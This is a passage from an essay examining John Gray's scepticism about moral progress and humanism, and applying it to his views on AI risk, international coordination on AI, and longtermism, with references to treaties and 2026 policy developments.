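Gray's own example, torture, supports his case better. The United States ratified the United Nations convention against torture in 1994, and most people thought the rule was settled. Within a decade the CIA was waterboarding prisoners with the approval of government lawyers. But officials kept the programme secret and denied that it was torture, which suggests that the rule still had some force. President Obama banned the methods in 2009, and Congress limited interrogation by law in 2015.

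Gray can describe this as one more round of gain and loss, but the loss was much smaller than the earlier gain. Many European courts once tortured suspects openly as a normal part of criminal procedure, and the United States did not return to that after 2001. Gains and losses can alternate while each low point is better than the one before. To support the strong claim, Gray would have to show that losses usually reverse most of the earlier gains.

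King writes that people may not develop but their institutions do, for better or worse, and never irreversibly. Another Hitler could sweep away the rights people now have, and King thinks this is exactly why they are worth defending. So he accepts the weak claim and still believes in improvement. His distinction also challenges Gray's view that each generation has to learn ethics and politics afresh, since laws and courts can preserve some of what one generation learned for the next.

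### Who are the humanists?

The critic Terry Eagleton, reviewing *Straw Dogs* in the Guardian in 2002, said that Gray's enemy was "not so much a straw dog as a straw man". He meant a starry-eyed sort of rationalist who had died out with the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill. Postel objected in The Nation that Gray writes as though humanists reject what Darwin showed about humans and other animals, when in fact they hailed Darwin from the beginning as an ally against superstition. He added that Gray names no specific humanists who reject Darwin's findings.

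Gray partly answers this in his review of Pinker, where he names two such thinkers. He points out that Mill lived until 1873 but never mentioned Darwin in his seminal works. Pinker does accept Darwin, and Gray thinks this leads him into a contradiction. Pinker defended the idea of a fixed human nature in *The Blank Slate* (2002), but nine years later he described a transformation in how humans behave. Gray writes that if Darwin is even roughly right, there is "no rational basis for expecting any revolution in human behaviour".

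Pinker is a real and influential opponent, so Eagleton's charge is too sweeping. But Gray's argument against Pinker doesn't work. Gray says in the same review that evolution has left people with some impulses towards conflict and others towards cooperation. If so, their behaviour depends partly on their circumstances, and it can change a great deal while their nature stays the same. German armies invaded France in 1870, 1914 and 1940 but have not done so since, and nobody attributes that change to evolution.

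Gray is also inconsistent about the Enlightenment. When Pinker attributes "a coherent philosophy" to thinkers from Hobbes to Mill, Gray objects that they were too different to share one, and that Pinker leaves out Marx, Lenin and the Jacobins, who favoured political violence. But Gray's own case against liberalism relies on a single "Enlightenment project", an idea the philosopher Brian Barry called a crude caricature. Gray replies, according to Bacon, that Enlightenment thinkers differed about reason and progress but that a significant number still wanted to build a universal civilisation through reason. Thinkers can share an aim while disagreeing about doctrine, but Pinker could defend his own list in the same way, and Gray can't fairly reject that defence.

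David Gordon, a libertarian philosopher, reviewed *Straw Dogs* for Mises Daily in *Contempt for Life*, where he objects to Gray's use of an idea's origin as evidence against it. Gray calls the idea that moral laws apply to everyone a Christian invention and asks whether it is "just an ugly superstition". Gordon doubts the history, since the Hebrew Bible already has laws given to Noah that bind everybody, but he mainly argues that a Christian origin would not count against the idea. Gray accepts something similar about progress when he allows that illusions may contain some truth, but in this passage he relies mainly on the idea's Christian origin. Gordon adds that the fact that many societies practised slavery is no argument against a rule forbidding it, because a moral rule tells people what they ought to do. Gray's own position depends on this too, since he counts torture and persecution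 as universal evils even though both are common in history.

### Freedom and reason

Much of Gray's evidence about human nature comes from people in terrible conditions. An essay in New Humanist retells one of his main examples, from the memoir of Roman Frister, who was imprisoned in an Auschwitz labour camp at sixteen. Another prisoner raped him and stole his cap, knowing that guards would shoot anyone who came to roll call without one. Frister took a sleeping man's cap. When he heard the shot the next morning, he was delighted to be alive. The essay replies that Frister later felt enough defiance to write the story down.

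King makes a similar point about a scene that Gray borrows from Norman Lewis, in which diners in wartime Naples ignore weeping blind girls. Lewis wrote that he would never recover from the memory, and King asks why Lewis should feel that way unless he had the sympathy that the other diners lacked. Gray's examples still show that people in extreme danger often abandon each other. But if decency depends so heavily on conditions, people have a strong reason to improve them, and most humanists would say they are trying to do that.

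The New Humanist essay also discusses free will, which Gray calls "a trick of perspective" because there is no inner person directing what we do. The French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre agreed that there is no such person but concluded that people are free. He thought an inner director would be a product of biology and upbringing and would only transmit their influence. A man in a rage sees another man's face as deserving a punch. Once he notices that he is seeing it this way, he has to decide whether to go on, and Sartre thought freedom begins with that decision.

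*Straw Dogs* came before this essay, so it doesn't reply to it, but it does show where Gray would disagree. He writes that people are free only if their acts originate with them, and that nobody chooses what they are born as. Gordon answers that believers in free will say we choose our actions, not our characters. Sartre's example shows that Gray needs a further argument to get from "there is no inner self" to "there is no freedom", though it doesn't prove that the man's decision is free of earlier causes. The essay also describes a humanism that makes no promise of progress, since for Sartre nobody is ever finished and each person has to begin again. Gray defines humanism as belief in progress, which leaves this kind out.

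The American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to a different omission when he reviewed *The Silence of Animals*. *Humanist myths*, in First Things, reports that he thought Gray had "nothing to offer" on how human minds created scientific knowledge. Gray calls human uniqueness a myth inherited from religion, but no other animal has anything like physics. Both men see a tension between naturalism and the special standing of human reason. Gray gives up reason's special standing, while Nagel, unlike a typical humanist, questions whether naturalism is true.

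King raises the same question from a naturalist standpoint. In *The Silence of Animals*, Gray writes that scientific inquiry shows humans are not rational animals. King answers that they are "rational enough to have science", and that the useful question is whether they can build political institutions that encourage their reason and restrain the rest of their nature. He also finds Gray unsure about science itself, which Gray at one point describes as a shelter that humans put up against "a world they cannot know". If Gray means this, he can no longer claim that progress accumulates in science but not in ethics.

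Gray had given a partial answer two years earlier, in his review of Pinker. Even if science is the pursuit of truth, he wrote, "it doesn't follow that anything similar is possible in other areas of human life". He is right, so Nagel's point about physics doesn't by itself establish moral progress. But this doesn't rule out similar progress elsewhere. Air-accident investigators, for example, work out why a plane crashed and change the rules so that other crews don't repeat the mistake. Politics is harder, because people disagree about the goals as well as the facts. Gray's pluralism is a reason to expect such methods to fail where goods really conflict, as mercy and justice do, but not much of a reason to expect failure where nearly everyone wants the same thing.

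## What do the objections mean for his views on AI safety and longtermism?

Gray doubts that people would get very far by working on AI safety without first agreeing about values, even though almost everybody wants to avoid being killed by AI. Like many safety researchers, he thinks AI is dangerous, but he also thinks nobody is in a position to control it.

### A danger nobody can remove

*The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) begins with I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would design machines cleverer still. Good first thought that human survival depended on building one soon. By 1998 he wanted to replace "survival" with "extinction", because he believed international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. Gray agrees about the competition. After Elon Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter in March 2023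 asking AI laboratories to pause their work, Gray wrote that there was "no chance of any pause", and no leading laboratory paused.

He also applies his view that humanity is not a collective agent. "There is no species-wide agent that could guide new technologies," he writes.

Gray returned to the subject in April 2026, when he reviewed a biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The review, *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, calls global bans "unenforceable". He argues that "there is no 'we' that could halt the process", because the United States or the European Union might forbid some research, but China and a growing number of other countries would carry on.

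Gray is just as doubtful that a superhuman AI would solve society's problems. An early DeepMind business plan listed stabilising capitalism after the 2008 crash as one such problem, but he points out that socialists and environmentalists saw the crash as a reason to replace capitalism. People also disagree about whether legal assisted dying makes a society better or worse. On his pluralist view, such conflicts "are not technically soluble problems".

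In both essays Gray traces the idea of a single godlike machine to monotheism. He expects "a pantheon of contending gods" instead, with rival systems serving hostile states. He describes a disaster in which a very fast nuclear war kills billions of people and probably destroys the systems too, since data centres need water and electricity.

Gray praises Hassabis for declining to sign the 2023 letter, and sees "more dignity in being a player" than in trying to leave the game. But Hassabis, the player Gray admires most, thinks that those developing AI could agree on some rules. He has proposed an international body to coordinate the last steps to human-level AI. In May 2023 he also signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

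### Does control require a "we"?

Most of the objections that bear on these essays come from older debates. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a leading longtermist, gives a good answer to the "no 'we'" argument, though he was not writing about Gray. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) grants that "humanity is not a coherent agent", but replies that this is true of all collective agents, and people still talk sensibly about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

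The comparison between humanity and a company is a bit too quick, because a company has a board that can make decisions and sack people who ignore them, and humanity doesn't. But Ord also mentions the eradication of smallpox, which is a much better argument because it required only enough governments that wanted the same result, not a single agent acting for the whole species. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958, the United States later contributed money and staff, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, although the two superpowers were enemies throughout.

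Gray's argument therefore lacks the premise that only an agent as large as humanity could steer a technology that affects all of humanity. In *The new age of magical thinking*, Gray (2024) writes that humankind's power over nature "turns out to be the power of some human beings over others", which counts against this premise. If he is right, some human beings do have power over what technology does, and the worry is who they are. He also writes that if there are remedies for ancient human evils, they are "ethical and political, not scientific", which leaves room for a political remedy here.

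His argument from competition is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on any view about collective agents. Gray (2025), in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, gives two examples of what happens to countries that stand apart from modern technology. Japan gave up its isolation after American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1905 it had industrialised enough to destroy a Russian fleet. Tibet stayed apart, and China invaded it in 1950. A government that believes this history will not give up a powerful technology while its rivals keep theirs. (It also fits badly with the 2023 essay, where Gray says that some societies might opt out of AI.)

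Whether competition defeats an agreement depends partly on how many parties the agreement needs. Suppose an agreement fails if any party breaks it, and each party independently has a 90% chance of complying. The agreement then holds about 73% of the time with three parties (0.9³) and about 35% with ten (0.9¹⁰). In late 2026, three American companies make the strongest public AI models and the best Chinese models are some months behind, so an agreement would still need only a few parties. If Gray is right that more countries will join the competition, that number will grow.

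Agreements can also change countries' incentives to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members banned trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

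AI is a harder case. Companies had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and military leaders did not see refrigerants as a source of decisive advantage in war. The capabilities that make an AI system dangerous are often the same ones that make it valuable. Instruments can detect a banned gas in the air, but a training run leaves no such trace, though it does need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to hide.

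The history of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 strongly supports Gray's pessimism, because it shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, said that it produced smallpox as a weapon, even though the Soviet government had proposed eradicating the disease.

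These cases support the view that a worldwide ban on advanced AI would be very hard to enforce, but not that nobody can steer AI at all. A ban is only one way to steer it. Another is to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Gray, who fears nuclear war, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 recognised a missile warning as a false alarm, and worries that faster machines will leave less time for such judgments. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and each can decide to keep people in charge of launching them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should keep control of that decision. Such a promise is hard to verify, but both countries have their own reasons for not wanting a computer error to start a war.

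### What governments and companies were doing in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the United States and China were cooperating more on AI than a reader of Gray's April essay might have expected. Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he gave no details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

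Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026). He published his company's figures on the measure OpenAI had suggested and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable.

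Some American states have gone further and passed laws. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

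None of this has visibly slowed anyone down. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). His March 2026 plan sought to override state AI laws, according to *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece in Dispatches.

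Gray's forecast that nobody would halt AI looks right so far. His broader claim that nobody can guide it looks weaker, because a state that makes a company submit to audits is guiding what the company does, if only a little. The discussions between governments and between companies are too recent to be strong evidence either way. A verified limit that a leading company kept to despite some disadvantage to itself would be real evidence against Gray, and talks that lapsed as soon as one side gained an advantage would be evidence for him.

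### Forecasts, gods and values

In the 2026 essay, Gray predicts that the "knowledge classes", such as translators, solicitors and accountants, face impoverishment like that of farm labourers displaced by tractors, and warns that AI "risks bringing a new age of mass poverty". A few paragraphs later he writes that electricity and the internet changed the world in ways "nobody could envision", and that human-level AI may do as much or more. If nobody could foresee the effects of electricity, it is hard to see how he can foresee those of AI. The word "risks" makes the prediction of mass poverty more modest, and people can reasonably worry about a danger without being able to predict it. But while uncertainty is a reason to watch closely and keep options open, it doesn't justify confidence that all attempts at control will fail, which is itself a forecast about politics.

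The argument about religion is weaker. As with progress, a hope's resemblance to a religious one does not show that it is false. Whether one AI system will dominate the others depends on factors such as how quickly a leading system can improve itself and whether its rivals can copy it. Gray's better reason for expecting several powerful systems is that rival states and companies are building them, and this reason does not depend on his point about monotheism. People who don't share his outlook can also doubt that AI will end humanity. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is sceptical of such forecasts too, and separates them from the more ordinary work of AI safety.

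Gray's argument is strongest on values. If engineers learned to make an AI system do exactly what its owners want, that would not settle whether a hospital or a secret police force should have it. In the 2024 essay Gray raises a similar question about plans to remove human faults by genetic engineering, and suggests that Stalin might have counted compassion for battlefield casualties as a fault. Safety researchers who hope that a technical solution will be enough need to answer this argument.

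Technical work could still be useful. A hospital and a police force would both want to know if their system's answers were deceptive. In the 2023 essay, Gray allows that some societies might adjust to AI's risks and use it mainly for purposes they think good. They could hardly do that with systems they could neither predict nor check, so his more hopeful scenario depends on some of the research working.

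### Would he reject longtermism?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. One way to do this is to reduce existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Save the Children's Children*, Baggini quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's short case for longtermism: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make their lives better.

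Gray does not appear to have written about longtermism by name, so his view of it has to be inferred. He has written about effective altruism, the movement that longtermism grew out of, whose members try to do as much good as they can. In *How and how not to be good* (2015), a review of a book by Peter Singer for the New York Review of Books, Gray objects that most people do not think a good life has to maximise anything. Singer relies on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of "the point of view of the Universe". Gray answers that without a God the universe has no point of view. He also borrows Bernard Williams's argument that a duty to maximise the good would force people to betray their deepest convictions. Jeff McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, complains that critics such as Gray rely on Williams's claims without adding to them or even defending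 them.

Gray came closer to the subject when he talked to Cowen about spending a billion dollars. He rejected effective altruists' extrapolations over "millions and millions of years" as too speculative, and said he would look 50 or 100 years ahead at most. In *Conversations with Tyler* he also compared two imaginary worlds, one with 100 billion people living good lives and no other species, and one with far fewer people and a thriving biosphere. He preferred the second, but it still has people living well.

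His strong claim about progress supports a better objection than any of these. Ord has estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If the risk is *r* in every century and never falls, humanity can expect to last another (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. That is five centuries if the risk is one in six, and 999 centuries, or about 100,000 years, if it is one in a thousand. The enormous future that longtermists want to protect is therefore likely only if the risk falls a long way and stays low. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection in detail.

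Ord expects people to become more careful. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong and reckless and will "have to grow up fast". Growing up here means a lasting improvement in how people govern themselves, which Gray says does not happen. Longtermists could answer that better vaccines or settlements on other planets might lower the risk without making anyone wiser. Gray grants that scientific knowledge accumulates, but he thinks migration to Mars would only take the struggle for resources into space.

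This objection does not affect a simpler case for preventing extinction, which counts only people alive today and does not assume that anybody is making progress. Suppose that a policy would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 1% to 0.9%. The policy would probably make no difference, but with about 8 billion people alive, it would save 8 million lives on average (0.001 × 8 billion).

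Gray could resist the calculation by denying that human survival matters. He writes in *Straw Dogs* that *Homo sapiens* is "not obviously worth preserving", a line quoted in The New York Review of Books. In another passage from the book, quoted in The Nation, he says that if machines replace people, the change will be no different from bacteria combining to form our earliest ancestors. But both passages are about the species, not the individual people the calculation is about. Gray counts genocide as an evil for everyone, so he can't be indifferent to the deaths of 8 billion people. By 2023 he didn't sound indifferent to the species either. He ended his first AI essay by listing what would vanish with the human world, including "the glance that began a love that changed us forever".

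Gray could say instead that no policy would reduce the risk by as much as 0.1 percentage points. In the 2026 essay he cites, without disputing it, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction within a few decades. If the lower figure is right, a policy would have to remove only a hundredth of the risk to reduce it by 0.1 points. Gray would have to be a fatalist about AI to be sure that no policy could do that much, not even keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons.

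His most reasonable reply is that all these numbers are guesses. That is true, and a good reason not to treat 8 million as a measurement. But a danger within a few decades falls inside the period that Gray told Cowen he would plan for, and his own choice of which animals to save also rested on rough guesses. He could also refuse to add up small chances of saving people, because he objects to maximising. He would then need another way to decide how much effort to put into preventing rare disasters, and it would be strange for someone who has urged people to take precautions to put in none.

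Gray could accept the calculation without becoming a longtermist. An essay in the New York Review of Books recalls how the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second would also destroy the whole human future. Someone who counts only the living would think the opposite, and would give far more weight to preventing the collapse of civilisation than to ensuring that a few people survive it.
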